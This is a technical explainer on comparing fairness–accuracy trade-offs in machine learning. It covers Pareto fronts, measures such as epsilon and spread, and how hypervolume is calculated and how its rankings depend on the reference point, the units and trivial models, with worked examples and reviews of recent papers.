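The benchmark included one postprocessing toolkit, OxonFair. On two datasets of skin images, it raised the equalized odds score (100 means no disparity) from 87 to 99 and from 95 to 99, with almost no change in predictive performance. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, it lowered the score from 82 to 78. These scores are not enough to determine whether Cruz and Hardt's result extends to images, which would require comparing whole fronts. The benchmark kept one model per method, selected by accuracy in each group, so a low equalized odds score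 may reflect the selection rule.

The benchmark also tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, without training them on the tasks. Its published averages allow a dominance comparison between the tuned ordinary model and four large vision-language models from 2024 and 2025: LLaVA-1.6 34B, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Scout. Five datasets have results for all of them, which gives 20 comparisons on accuracy and on the accuracy gap between groups:

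| Outcome | Comparisons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The vision-language model dominates | 4 | Gemma on UTKFace: accuracy 97.3% and gap 0.9 points, against 92.8% and 2.3 |
| The ordinary model dominates | 5 | Llama on CelebA: accuracy 83.7% and gap 7.6 points, against 86.6% and 6.8 |
| Incomparable | 11 | Gemma on CelebA: accuracy 74.0% and gap 4.5 points, against 86.6% and 6.8 |

Three of the four wins were on UTKFace, where the task was to identify a person's sex and the groups were defined by race. Newer vision-language models may do better, but these results give no reason to assume that a large general model is fairer than a small specialised one.

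Larger versions were not reliably fairer either. As LLaVA grew from 7 to 13 to 34 billion parameters, its average accuracy rose from 68.2% to 69.9% to 70.8%, but its average gap widened from 3.9 to 5.7 to 7.3 points, so none of the three sizes dominates another. The smallest Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, dominated the one with 32 billion on the same two averages.

### Measures of how two fronts differ

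When neither front is better, researchers often report numbers that describe particular aspects of each. The most common is hypervolume, the size of the region that a front dominates. Studies report several others beside it:

| Measure | Definition | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the other method's models that this method's models weakly dominate | 0 | 0 |
| Purity | Share of this method's models that remain undominated after pooling all methods' models | 1 | 1 |
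| Contribution | Share of the pooled front that comes from this method | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Spread (Δ) | Unevenness of the gaps between neighbouring models, plus the distance to the ends of the front; 0 is best | 0 | Needs two models |
| Spacing | Standard deviation of the distance from each model to its nearest neighbour; 0 is best | 0 | Needs two models |
| Additive epsilon | Amount to subtract from all of this method's values so that it weakly dominates the other | 0.09 | 0.06 |

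Coverage and purity count dominated models, so they don't measure how much better one method is than the other. They also don't show whether M or N is better, because neither method has a model that dominates one of the other's.

**Additive epsilon** measures how far each method is from covering the other, where covering means weakly dominating. Li and colleagues give the formula

ε(S, T) = max over t in T of { min over s in S of { max over objectives i of (sᵢ − tᵢ) } }

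To cover B, M can start from either of its models:

- From A: max(0.14 − 0.17, 0.22 − 0.08) = 0.14
- From C: max(0.26 − 0.17, 0.02 − 0.08) = 0.09

The easier way is from C, so M must improve by 0.09. N has only B, which must cover both of M's models:

- To cover A: max(0.17 − 0.14, 0.08 − 0.22) = 0.03
- To cover C: max(0.17 − 0.26, 0.08 − 0.02) = 0.06

N must improve by 0.06 to meet the harder requirement. Both numbers are positive, so neither method covers the other. If a method covers the other, its epsilon is zero or negative. The epsilon of {B} against {D} is −0.02, because B could be worse by 0.02 on both objectives and still weakly dominate D.

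By this measure N is closer to covering M than M is to covering N, but the comparison depends on treating 0.01 of error as equal to 0.01 of disparity. If the company gives disparity twice the weight of error, M still needs 0.09, but N now needs 0.12, and the ranking reverses. Epsilon also depends on only one objective of one model in each set. The company could reduce A's disparity from 0.22 to 0.18 without changing either epsilon value.

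**Spread** has the following formula for two objectives:

Δ = (d₁ + d₂ + Σ|gap − average gap|) / (d₁ + d₂ + Σ gap)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the method's two outermost models to the ends of the true front, and each gap is the distance between two neighbouring models. Suppose the true front ends at A and C. M then has one gap and reaches both ends, so its Δ is 0, the best possible score. If M also produced B, the gaps would be about 0.143 and 0.108, Δ would rise to 0.14, and spacing would rise from 0 to about 0.01. Both scores would get worse even though {A, B, C} is better than {A, C}.

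Li and colleagues call a measure Pareto compliant if a set that weakly dominates another never gets a worse score. Coverage, epsilon and hypervolume are compliant, but spread and spacing are not. Purity can violate this condition when a study pools three or more methods. Suppose one method yields B and C, a second yields only B, and a third yields a model with error 0.25 and disparity 0.02, which dominates C. The first method has a better set than the second, but its purity is 1/2 and the second's is 1.

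Li and colleagues advise comparing two sets by spread and spacing only when neither set weakly dominates the other. Even then, spacing gives little information, because models evenly spaced within a tiny region score well.

The measures often disagree. When Liu and Vicente compared their gradient method with a constraint method on 40 datasets, the constraint method scored slightly better on purity, and theirs scored better on spread and hypervolume. They first reduced each of their fronts to the same number of models as the constraint method's, because returning more models gives a method an advantage on several of these measures.

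A measure can also reward models that the company would never use. If the company must keep disparity at or below 0.05, A and B are irrelevant and M is better because it has C. Li and colleagues give an example from software testing in which one set of test plans scores better on eight common measures, but the other contains the cheapest plan that tests all of the code, which a team that must test all of it would want. They recommend removing unacceptable options before calculating any measure.

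### Combining several measures in one chart

Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework*, combine five scores for each system, where a system is a set of models with different trade-offs:

| Aspect of the front | Score |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the ideal and diversity together | Hypervolume |
| Number of options | Number of undominated models, divided by the highest number for any system in the comparison |
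| Efficiency of the search | Share of the system's models that are undominated |
| Evenness | 1 / (1 + standard deviation of the number of neighbours that each model has within a chosen radius) |
| Extent | Range of the front on each objective, divided by the full possible range and averaged over the objectives |

For M, with both objectives running from 0 to 1, the extent is (0.12 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.16. An older version multiplies the ranges, which gives 0.024. Özbulak and colleagues replaced it because one narrow range could pull the score close to zero. They also remove near-identical models before scoring, so that a system cannot raise its score by returning many copies of one model. The framework has no separate score for closeness to the true front, which is rarely known.

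A radar chart shows the five scores as distances from the centre along five axes, and joining them produces a pentagon. Özbulak and colleagues use the pentagon's area as an overall score, scaled so that a perfect system gets 1. The chart is meant for comparisons with three or more objectives, where a plot of the fronts becomes hard to read. They tested it on eye scans for glaucoma, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina:

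| Dataset | Hypervolume, systems 1 and 2 | Area, systems 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs | 0.64, 0.70 | 0.40, 0.44 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.86, 0.79 | 0.29, 0.26 |
| Glaucoma scans | 0.76, 0.73 | 0.28, 0.35 |

On the glaucoma scans, hypervolume and area rank the two systems differently. System 1 was trained to reduce disparity between the sexes, and system 2 to reduce disparity between races. Özbulak and colleagues conclude from the area that system 2 offers the better trade-offs. Its advantage in area comes from having more undominated models, a larger share of them and more even spacing. These help a hospital that wants many options, but they don't make any single option better.

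The area can even be larger for a front that another front dominates, because a front with a single model always scores 0 on extent and low on number, however good the model is. In one of their simulations, a system with eight undominated models had a larger area than a system with one (0.43 against 0.12), despite a smaller hypervolume (0.09 against 0.24).

The area also depends on the order of the axes, which is arbitrary, because after scaling it equals the average product of neighbouring scores. For the chest X-rays, the published order gives system 1 the larger area, 0.29 against 0.26. Ordering the axes as hypervolume, extent, number, share and evenness reverses the ranking, and the same rounded scores then give 0.249 for system 1 and 0.257 for system 2.

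The five separate scores avoid this problem, and a hospital can decide which of them matter for its purpose. Özbulak and colleagues suggest that hypervolume may be the first score to consult, and Li and colleagues recommend it as the usual first choice among measures of overall quality.

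## Hypervolume: definition, calculation and what it guarantees

The hypervolume of a set of models is the size of the region that the set dominates, up to a chosen reference point. It gives every front a single number, so it can rank even methods whose fronts cross, such as M and N. Eckart Zitzler and Lothar Thiele introduced it in 1998 to compare evolutionary algorithms on a knapsack problem, where the task is to pick the most profitable items that fit within a weight limit. Each choice of items earned separate profits in two or more knapsacks. Zitzler and Thiele (1999), in *Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, called the hypervolume the "size of the space covered". With two knapsacks, they drew a rectangle from zero profit up to each solution's pair of profits and measured the area that the rectangles covered together.

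Lower error and disparity are better, so the rectangles run the other way, from each model's values up to a bad reference point. The worst possible error and disparity for the company's models are both 1, so the reference point is (1, 1).

### Definition and calculation

Let S be a set of models and r the reference point. The box [p, r] of a model p contains every point that p weakly dominates and that is no worse than r. In the definition of Guerreiro and colleagues, the hypervolume is

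H(S) = size of the union of the boxes [p, r], for every p in S that is no worse than r

A union counts overlapping parts only once. Method M produced A (0.14, 0.22) and C (0.26, 0.02). A's box is 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 wide and 1 − 0.22 = 0.78 high, so its area is 0.6708. C's box has an area of 0.74 × 0.98 = 0.7252. The two boxes share a region of 0.74 × 0.78 = 0.5772, so M's hypervolume is

0.6708 + 0.7252 − 0.5772 = 0.8188

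It is easier to cut the region into horizontal slices that do not overlap:

1. Remove the dominated models.
2. Sort the rest from lowest to highest error, which also sorts them from highest to lowest disparity.
3. For each model, multiply (1 − error) by the drop in disparity since the previous model. For the first model, the drop starts from 1.
4. Add up the results.

For M, this gives 0.86 × 0.78 + 0.74 × 0.20 = 0.8188. Method N has only B (0.17, 0.08), so its hypervolume is 0.83 × 0.92 = 0.7636. If the company pools the two methods, there are three slices:

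| Model | Width | Height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 | 1 − 0.22 = 0.78 | 0.6708 |
| B | 1 − 0.17 = 0.83 | 0.22 − 0.08 = 0.14 | 0.1162 |
| C | 1 − 0.26 = 0.74 | 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06 | 0.0444 |
| Total | | | 0.8314 |

Adding D would not change the total, because D's box lies entirely inside B's.

### The share of limits that a set can meet

Suppose the company sets a maximum error x and a maximum disparity y, each between 0 and 1. A model meets both limits exactly when it weakly dominates the point (x, y). The square of all possible pairs of limits has an area of 1, so the hypervolume is the share of pairs that at least one model in the set meets. With a reference point other than (1, 1), the company would divide the hypervolume by the area of the box between (0, 0) and the reference point to get the share of pairs within that box.

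M can meet about 82% of all pairs of limits and N about 76%. The three hypervolumes above also show how far the two methods overlap:

| Who can meet the limits | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both methods | 0.7510 |
| Only M | 0.0678 |
| Only N | 0.0126 |
| Neither | 0.1686 |

The choice between M and N therefore matters for only about 8% of the pairs of limits. M has the larger hypervolume because it covers more of that 8%, but a company that wants an error of at most 0.20 and a disparity of at most 0.10 can use only N. Hypervolume counts every pair equally, including those with a maximum error of 0.90, which no company would set.

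The company cannot reach a hypervolume of 1, which would require a model with no error and no disparity. For its two equal groups, Zhao and Gordon's bound requires overall error to be at least (0.20 − disparity) / 2. This rules out a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0.10, 0) and (0, 0.20), which has an area of 0.01. The hypervolume therefore cannot exceed 0.99, even if the company knows exactly which applicants are suitable.

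The perfect predictor, with error 0 and disparity 0.20, has a hypervolume of 0.80 on its own. M has a higher hypervolume, even though both of its models make many mistakes, because C can meet strict limits on disparity that the perfect predictor cannot.

### What a larger hypervolume proves

Hypervolume guarantees that H(S) > H(T) whenever S is better than T and the reference point is worse than every model in both sets on every objective. Most other measures of a front lack this guarantee.

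The proof has two steps. First, for each model in T, some model in S weakly dominates it, so every box of T lies inside a box of S, and S covers at least as much as T. Second, S contains a model s that no model in T weakly dominates, so every model in T is worse than s on at least one objective. A small enough box with its best corner at s therefore lies outside T's region, so S covers strictly more than T.

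For example, {A, B} is better than {B}, and its hypervolume is larger by the area of the strip between A's error and B's, which is 0.03 × 0.78 = 0.0234. The condition on the reference point is necessary. With a reference point of (1, 0.22), A's box would have no height, and both sets would have a hypervolume of 0.83 × 0.14 = 0.1162.

The converse of the guarantee is false. M has a larger hypervolume than N, but M is not better than N, because neither of M's models weakly dominates B. The same happens with single models. D's hypervolume is 0.81 × 0.90 = 0.729 and A's is 0.6708, yet A and D are incomparable. The valid conclusions are these:

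| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| H(S) > H(T) | S is better than T, or the two are incomparable |
| H(S) = H(T) | S and T have the same front, or the two are incomparable |

If a new method's front has a larger hypervolume than the old method's, the old front cannot be better. A researcher still has to check dominance between the models to show that the new front is better.

Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues proved in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (2003) that no other score would remove this limitation. If each set gets a fixed number of scores, calculated without using the other set, no rule for comparing those scores can always determine whether one set is better.

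The argument uses a descending line of points, none of which dominates another. Suppose S contains several of these points, including s, and T contains points from the line but not s. S is better than the one-point set {s}, but T is not. If S and T had identical scores, a rule that used only the scores would have to give the same answer when comparing each with {s}, and one answer would be wrong. Different sets therefore need different scores. But the line contains more sets of points, including infinite ones, than there are possible lists of scores.

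If the sets are limited in size, a single number could work in principle, because its digits could encode every model's objective values. Zitzler and colleagues point out that such a number would have little practical use because it would not measure how much better one set is than another.

Measures that use both sets at once can show whether one set is better or the two are incomparable, which separate hypervolumes leave open. The company can calculate how much hypervolume each set adds to the other. N adds 0.0126 to M, and M adds 0.0678 to N. Since both numbers are positive, the methods are incomparable. If one set adds nothing and the other adds something, the second set is better, provided that the reference point is worse than every model. For example, D adds nothing to {B}, while B adds 0.7636 − 0.729 = 0.0346 to {D}. Calculating these two numbers takes hardly any more work than calculating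 the two separate hypervolumes.

According to Guerreiro and colleagues, hypervolume and measures derived from it were still the only single-set scores in 2020 that always rise when a set improves. For instance, if the company reduces A's disparity from 0.22 to 0.18, M's hypervolume rises by 0.04 × 0.12 = 0.0048, but the additive epsilon from the previous section stays the same.

### How much each model adds

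A model's contribution is the hypervolume that the set would lose without it. In the pooled set {A, B, C}, the contributions are:

| Model | Hypervolume on its own | Contribution to {A, B, C} |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6708 | 0.03 × 0.78 = 0.0234 |
| B | 0.7636 | 0.09 × 0.14 = 0.0126 |
| C | 0.7252 | 0.74 × 0.06 = 0.0444 |

B has the largest hypervolume on its own but the smallest contribution, because A and C already cover most of its box. A contribution therefore shows how replaceable a model is rather than how good it is. Dominated models can distort contributions. If D were still in the set, removing B would reduce the hypervolume by only 0.0042, since D would cover most of the gap. Guerreiro and colleagues also recommend calculating a contribution from differences between coordinates, as in the table, because subtracting one large hypervolume from another can lose numerical precision.

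Suppose the company wants to keep only two of A, B, C and D. The pair with the largest hypervolume is {A, C}, with 0.8188, followed by {B, C} with 0.8080, {C, D} with 0.7882 and {A, B} with 0.7870. B is the best single model but is not in the best pair, so a company that chose one model at a time would pick B, then C, and end up with the second-best pair.

This greedy method reaches 98.7% of the best possible hypervolume in the example. Guerreiro and colleagues explain that it always reaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e), because the hypervolume a model adds never increases as the set grows. Finding the exact best subset is NP-hard with three or more objectives, so the guarantee is useful for long lists of models.

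D is not in the best pair, which follows from a result that Fleischer (2002) proved in *The Measure of Pareto Optima*. If a set is limited to fewer models than there are points on the Pareto front, the set with the largest hypervolume contains only Pareto-optimal models with different objective values. If the limit is high enough to fit the whole front, the hypervolume is largest exactly when the set includes every point on the front.

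Fleischer concludes that hypervolume is the best measure for judging optimisation algorithms. The theorem is a good reason to use hypervolume as the goal of a search, since maximising it cannot lead to a dominated model, but a weaker reason to rank methods by hypervolume. The pairs {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} have different hypervolumes, but all consist of Pareto-optimal models, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one pair to another.

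### Which improvements count most

Hypervolume does not ask anyone how much error a given amount of disparity is worth, but it has an exchange rate built in. The rate depends on the other models in the set:

| Improvement of 0.01 | Increase in the method's hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Less error for A, in M | 0.0078 |
| Less disparity for A, in M | 0.0012 |
| Less error for C, in M | 0.0020 |
| Less disparity for C, in M | 0.0074 |
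| Less error for B, in N | 0.0092 |
| Less disparity for B, in N | 0.0083 |

Reducing model A's error adds 6.5 times as much hypervolume as reducing its disparity by the same amount. Lower error adds a strip along the full height of A's box, while lower disparity adds a strip only between A's error and C's, because C already covers the area further to the right. For C, reducing disparity adds more than reducing error. With this reference point, hypervolume therefore puts a lot of weight on making the most accurate model more accurate and the fairest model fairer. An applicant assessed by model A might well care more about its disparity than its error.

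Between the two ends, hypervolume favours knee points, the places where a front bends sharply towards the ideal. At a knee, improving either objective a little further costs a lot of the other. Li and colleagues give an example with two sets of solutions from the same Pareto front and a reference point of (13, 11):

| Set | Solutions | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Two knee points | (2, 6), (9, 2) | 11 × 5 + 4 × 4 = 71 |
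| Three other points | (1, 10), (7, 5), (12, 1.5) | 12 × 1 + 6 × 5 + 1 × 3.5 = 45.5 |

No solution in either set dominates a solution in the other. Many people would prefer the knee points, and the hypervolume ranking is right for them. But someone who needs the first objective to be no higher than 1 can use only the second set, even though its hypervolume is much smaller. Zitzler and Thiele warned in 1999 that the measure may give more weight to convex parts of a front than to concave ones, and so overrate some solutions.

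### Three or more objectives

With three objectives, each box is a block and the hypervolume is a volume. The guarantee and its proof stay the same, except that the share is of triples of limits instead of pairs.

Suppose that the company adds the equalized odds difference as a third objective. It was 0.10 for A, 0.125 for B and 0.02 for D. A common way to calculate the volume is to cut it into layers along one objective and to find the area of each layer as before:

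| Limit on equalized odds difference | Models that meet it | Thickness | Area | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.10 | D | 0.08 | 0.7290 | 0.0583 |
| 0.10 to 0.125 | A, D | 0.025 | 0.7680 | 0.0192 |
| 0.125 to 1 | A, B, D | 0.875 | 0.7870 | 0.6886 |
| Total | | | | 0.7661 |

Without D, the total would be 0.7054. D added nothing with two objectives because B dominated it, but with three objectives B no longer does. The total for the three models fell from 0.7870 to 0.7661 even though no model changed. On scales from 0 to 1 with a reference value of 1, an extra objective cannot increase the hypervolume, so hypervolumes for two and three objectives are not comparable.

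The calculation also takes longer. Adding and subtracting overlaps, as in the first calculation for M, requires up to 2ⁿ − 1 terms for n models, which is more than a million for 20 models. Calculating in layers is much faster, but in a typical algorithm of this kind, each further objective multiplies the running time by about n. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a faster algorithm for three objectives, with a running time roughly proportional to n log n, which grows only slightly more quickly than n. For an arbitrary number of objectives, the problem is #P-hard, which means that an efficient exact method would also solve a large class of very difficult counting problems. Researchers therefore do not expect to find one.

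The time needed to calculate hypervolume hardly matters when comparing a few hundred models on error and disparity, since training the models takes far longer. It does matter for search algorithms that recalculate hypervolume at every step, and these often use approximations when there are many objectives.

### An experiment with sample weights

Saini and colleagues used hypervolume to compare three ways of weighting training examples. When an example has a larger weight, a mistake on it counts for more during training. All the models were random forests with the same settings, and each run produced 1,000 of them:

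| Method | Source of the weights | What varied among the 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Every example has a weight of 1 | The random seed |
| Deterministic weights | A formula applied to the dataset | The random seed |
| Evolved weights | A genetic algorithm | The weights |

The formula comes from Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders. For each combination of group and outcome, it divides the number of people expected if group and outcome were unrelated by the actual number. The company has 300 suitable applicants and the two groups are equal in size, so we would expect 150 suitable applicants in each. Group 1 has 200, so each of these applicants gets a weight of 150 / 200 = 0.75. Group 2 has 100, so each of them gets 150 / 100 = 1.5.

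The genetic algorithm started with 20 sets of weights and improved them over 50 generations, selecting for both predictive performance and fairness. Each set has one weight for every combination of sensitive features and outcome, so the company's would have four. *Optimizing fairness tradeoffs in machine learning with multiobjective meta-models* (La Cava, 2023) took a similar approach. It evolved a model that turns people's protected attributes into weights, and found better trade-offs than the leading methods of the time.

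The experiment used accuracy and AUROC to measure predictive performance. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For fairness, it used the demographic parity difference and a subgroup false negative measure, which compares how often the model misses positive cases in each subgroup with how often it does so overall. Combining one performance measure with one fairness measure gave four possible pairs of objectives.

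Nine of the eleven datasets were public. Each had between 303 and 6,172 records, on subjects such as heart disease, school grades and credit. The other two came from a Los Angeles hospital that screened patients for depression after they gave birth.

Saini and colleagues ran each combination of method, pair of objectives and dataset 20 times, each time with a different split into training and test data. For each run, they formed a front from the test results of its 1,000 models and calculated the front's hypervolume from the reference point (1, 1), which gave 2,640 hypervolumes in total. Because they used test results to choose the models on each front, the fronts look somewhat better than they would on new data.

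They then tested each dataset and pair of objectives separately. A Friedman test ranked the three methods within each run and checked whether the ranks differed by more than chance would explain. If they did, Wilcoxon tests compared the methods two at a time, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. The number of datasets on which evolved weights had a significantly larger hypervolume was:

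| Objectives | Ahead of both other methods | Ahead of one | Ahead of neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and demographic parity | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC and demographic parity | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| AUROC and subgroup false negatives | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Accuracy and subgroup false negatives | 3 | 0 | 8 |

The totals in the paper's text agree with its detailed results, but the paper slightly overstates one conclusion, that evolved weights did better than the other methods on every dataset for at least one pair of objectives. On NLSY, a dataset for predicting income, evolved weights beat equal weights for two pairs but never beat deterministic weights.

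The results are good evidence that evolved weights usually cover more combinations of limits when fairness means demographic parity. In any run where the evolved weights had the larger hypervolume, the other method's front cannot have been better. But the hypervolume may be larger mostly because the evolved weights give a wider range of trade-offs. Forests that differ only in their random seed are likely to have similar error and disparity, whereas different weights can produce both very accurate and very fair models. M beats N in the same way, by having a model at each end. A company that wants low error above all might do just as well with equal weights, but it could not tell this from the hypervolumes.

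A fairer test would also let the other two methods vary their trade-off, for instance by postprocessing their forests to a series of disparity limits, as Cruz and Hardt did. Saini and colleagues also acknowledge that the genetic algorithm has to train the model many times to evolve the weights, while the formula needs only one training run.

A significant difference may still be small, since these tests depend on how consistently one method comes out ahead. Another version of the paper adds a regression that estimates the size of the differences across all datasets. On the regression's scale, the advantage of evolved over equal weights was:

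| Predictive measure | With demographic parity | With subgroup false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.05, with an interval that includes zero |

The regression confirms that the choice of fairness measure matters more than the choice of predictive measure. It shows no clear difference between deterministic and equal weights for any pair of objectives. The formula could still have exchanged accuracy for fairness in the forests without changing the hypervolume much, because a model with error 0.17 and disparity 0.08 has the same hypervolume as one with error 0.08 and disparity 0.17.

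Saini and colleagues suggest that demographic parity may be easier to improve without losing predictive performance. They warn that a model can improve demographic parity by giving fewer people a positive decision, as in their six-person example. So evolved weights did best on the objectives where a larger hypervolume is the weakest evidence that anyone is better off.

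## How the reference point, the units and trivial models change hypervolume rankings

Saini and colleagues calculated every hypervolume from the reference point (1, 1). With that reference point, the company's method M, with models A (error 0.14, disparity 0.22) and C (0.26, 0.02), has a hypervolume of 0.8188, while method N, which has only model B (0.17, 0.08), has 0.7636. The two sets are incomparable, so the guarantee that a better set has a larger hypervolume does not determine their order. Their order depends on the reference point, the scale of each objective and whether either method includes a trivial model.

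### Moving the reference point

Suppose the company would never accept an error above 0.30 or a disparity above 0.25, and uses these values as the reference point. N's hypervolume is then 0.13 × 0.17 = 0.0221, which is now larger than M's, 0.16 × 0.03 + 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.0128. N can meet 29% of the pairs of error and disparity limits inside the new box, and M can meet 17%.

The areas that only one method covers explain the reversal. If r₁ is the reference value for error and r₂ the one for disparity, these areas are:

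| Area covered by only one method | Formula | At (1, 1) | At (0.30, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M alone, because of A | 0.03 × (r₂ − 0.22) | 0.0234 | 0.0009 |
| M alone, because of C | 0.06 × (r₁ − 0.26) | 0.0444 | 0.0024 |
| N alone, because of B | 0.09 × 0.14 | 0.0126 | 0.0126 |

The area that B adds lies between A and C, so its size does not depend on the reference point. A and C add strips that extend to the reference point and grow as it moves away. A distant reference point therefore favors sets with extreme models, and a near one favors balanced models. For reference points beyond M's worst values, M ranks first exactly when 2r₁ + r₂ is greater than 1.16.

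Li and colleagues give an example with more solutions. One set has two extreme solutions, (0, 5) and (5, 0), and the other has four between them, (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). With the reference point (6, 6), the inner set has a hypervolume of 19 and the extreme set 11. With (11, 11), the inner set has 94 and the extreme set 96. For a reference point (r, r), the inner set covers an area of 10 that the extreme set misses, while the extreme set covers two strips, with a total area of 2 × (r − 5), that the inner set misses. The two sets therefore tie at r = 10, and the extreme set ranks higher when r is larger.

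Researchers can easily move the reference point in the wrong direction, because raising the reference value for one objective rewards models that do well on the other. C has the lowest disparity, but its strip runs along the error axis, so the strip grows when r₁, the reference value for error, increases. A researcher who wants to reward low disparity must therefore raise r₁.

Two sets of models are incomparable if their hypervolume ranking reverses between two reference points that are both worse than all the models. If one set were better, it would have the larger hypervolume at every such point.

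### Adding a constant predictor

The constant predictor K rejects everyone and has error 0.30 and disparity 0. Adding it to N doesn't make N more useful to a company that wants to hire someone, but with the reference point at (1, 1), it adds a strip of area 0.70 × 0.08 = 0.056. This raises N's hypervolume from 0.7636 to 0.8196, just above M's 0.8188.

K alone has a hypervolume of 0.70, more than the 0.6708 of A, the most accurate model. If only 10% of applicants were suitable, rejecting everyone would have an error of 0.10 and a hypervolume of 0.90. A high hypervolume with the reference point (1, 1) may therefore be due more to the dataset than to the method.

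If the company adds K to both methods, M leads again, by 0.8328 to 0.8196. This is a reasonable way to treat them equally, since anyone can reject all applicants without training a model. It also has the same effect as moving the reference point to (0.30, 1). K covers every pair of limits with a maximum error of 0.30 or more, so the methods can differ only on stricter error limits. Subtracting K's 0.70 from the scores leaves 0.1328 and 0.1196, the hypervolumes of M and N at (0.30, 1).

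Deleting constant predictors is less reliable, because some models are nearly constant. A model that invites one suitable applicant from each group and rejects the other 998 has an error of 0.298 and a disparity of 0. Adding it would raise N's hypervolume to 0.8198, slightly more than adding K does.

Trivial models do appear in experiments. In *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained language classifiers to recognise toxic comments, with different weights on accuracy and fairness. At the setting that favoured fairness most, a weighted sum of the two losses produced a model with close to zero disparity but only 50.8% accuracy, compared with 74.4% at equal preference. Du and colleagues remark that it behaved like a random model. It did not distort the ranking, because the weighted sum still had the lowest hypervolume of the seven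 methods they compared. But when the reference point is distant, a model like this can determine which of two methods with similar hypervolumes ranks higher.

### Changing the units

A change of units is harmless if it is linear and applies to the reference point as well. Suppose the company replaces error e with a × e + b, where a is positive. The width of a model's box becomes

(a × r₁ + b) − (a × e + b) = a × (r₁ − e)

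Multiplying error by a constant *a* makes every box *a* times as wide, so every hypervolume becomes *a* times as large. Rescaling disparity has the same effect on hypervolume. If the company reports error as a percentage, N still leads at the reference point (0.30, 0.25), now by 2.21 to 1.28.

This also means that multiplying disparity by 5 doesn't make it more important, because the reference value grows by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. However, the factor must be the same for all methods. If a researcher divided each method's disparities by that method's own highest disparity, M's would become about 4.5 times as large (1 / 0.22) and N's 12.5 times as large (1 / 0.08), so their hypervolumes would no longer be on the same scale.

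Nonlinear changes can reverse a ranking. At (0.35, 0.40), N leads by 0.0576 to 0.0558. If the company replaces disparity and its reference value with their square roots, M leads by 0.0638 to 0.0629. Square roots are strictly increasing, so every dominance relation stays the same. Only the sizes of the areas change:

| Area covered by only one method | Disparity | Square root of disparity |
|---|---|---|
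| M alone, because of A | 0.0054 | 0.0049 |
| M alone, because of C | 0.0054 | 0.0127 |
| N alone, because of B | 0.0126 | 0.0168 |

The square root stretches the low end of the scale, where C has its advantage, and compresses the high end.

Few researchers would take the square root of a disparity, but some might report the variance of the groups' selection rates instead of the gap. With two equally weighted groups, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap. Squaring the disparity also puts M ahead at this reference point, by 0.02776 to 0.02765, because it gives more weight to the high end of the scale, where A has its advantage. N leads on the gap itself but trails on both its square and its square root.

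All these reversals occur because hypervolume treats equal areas as equally valuable. With the reference point at (0.35, 0.40), a quarter of the pairs of limits have a maximum disparity of 0.10 or less. On the square-root scale, half do. The choice of scale therefore determines how much weight strict limits receive, even if nobody intended it to.

Replacing error with a training loss is a bigger change because the loss is not a function of error, so the replacement can also alter which models dominate others. In Celik and colleagues' experiments on COMPAS, a criminal records dataset, postprocessing had the lowest hypervolume of four methods on the training losses (0.881) and the highest on test error and disparity (0.645). The two calculations also use different data, so the change of measure may explain only part of the difference.

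### What recent fairness papers use

Fairness papers from 2025 and 2026 set the reference point in several ways. The examples below are not a survey of the field, but they are enough to show how much the rules differ. Applied to M and N alone, five of them give these hypervolumes:

| Rule | Reference point | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst possible values | (1, 1) | 0.8188 | 0.7636 |
| A more distant value for one objective, here error | (2, 1) | 1.7988 | 1.6836 |
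| Worst observed values plus 0.5 | (0.76, 0.72) | 0.4100 | 0.3776 |
| Worst observed values plus 0.05 | (0.31, 0.27) | 0.0185 | 0.0266 |
| Observed values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, plus a margin of 1/9 | (1.11, 1.11) after rescaling | 0.2346 | 0.6985 |

M ranks higher under the first three rules and N ranks higher under the last two, so a researcher who saw this table before choosing a rule could make either method win.

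Saini and colleagues fix the reference point at (1, 1). Sakata and Fukuchi do the same during training, when they choose the version of a model with the largest hypervolume on validation data. This point has the advantage of staying the same between training rounds, but it rewards extreme models and constant predictors. Scores from two papers that use it are comparable if the papers also share the dataset, the test data and the measures of error and disparity.

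Du and colleagues set the reference point at (2, 1) to favour fairness, because the fairness loss was harder to reduce than the classification loss. This favours fairness if the 2 is the reference value for classification loss. In the company's example, moving the reference value for error from 1 to 2 increases the area that C alone adds from 0.0444 to 0.1044, while A's stays at 0.0234. If the 2 applied to the fairness loss, it would favour accuracy instead. The order of the coordinates is unclear, because the paper puts fairness first in its preference vectors but plots it on the vertical axis. The new method's lead over the strongest earlier one was small, at 0.73 to 0.72 on toxic comments and 0.54 to 0.53 on biographies, so another reference point might have changed the ranking.

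*FairRF* (d'Aloisio and Moussa, 2026) sets the reference point at the worst observed value plus 0.5 on each objective. It uses an evolutionary search to tune random forests and to alter the sensitive attributes in part of the training data. Compared with four other kinds of classifier, the random forest had the largest hypervolume in five of eight combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. A margin of 0.5 is large when both objectives run from 0 to 1, so this rule favours extreme models almost as much as a reference point of (1, 1) does. The published scores are also hard to reconcile with the rule. If the hypervolume covers only accuracy and disparity, the margins give every front at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but most of the scores are lower and the smallest is 0.036. The calculation must have involved more measures or a different reference point.

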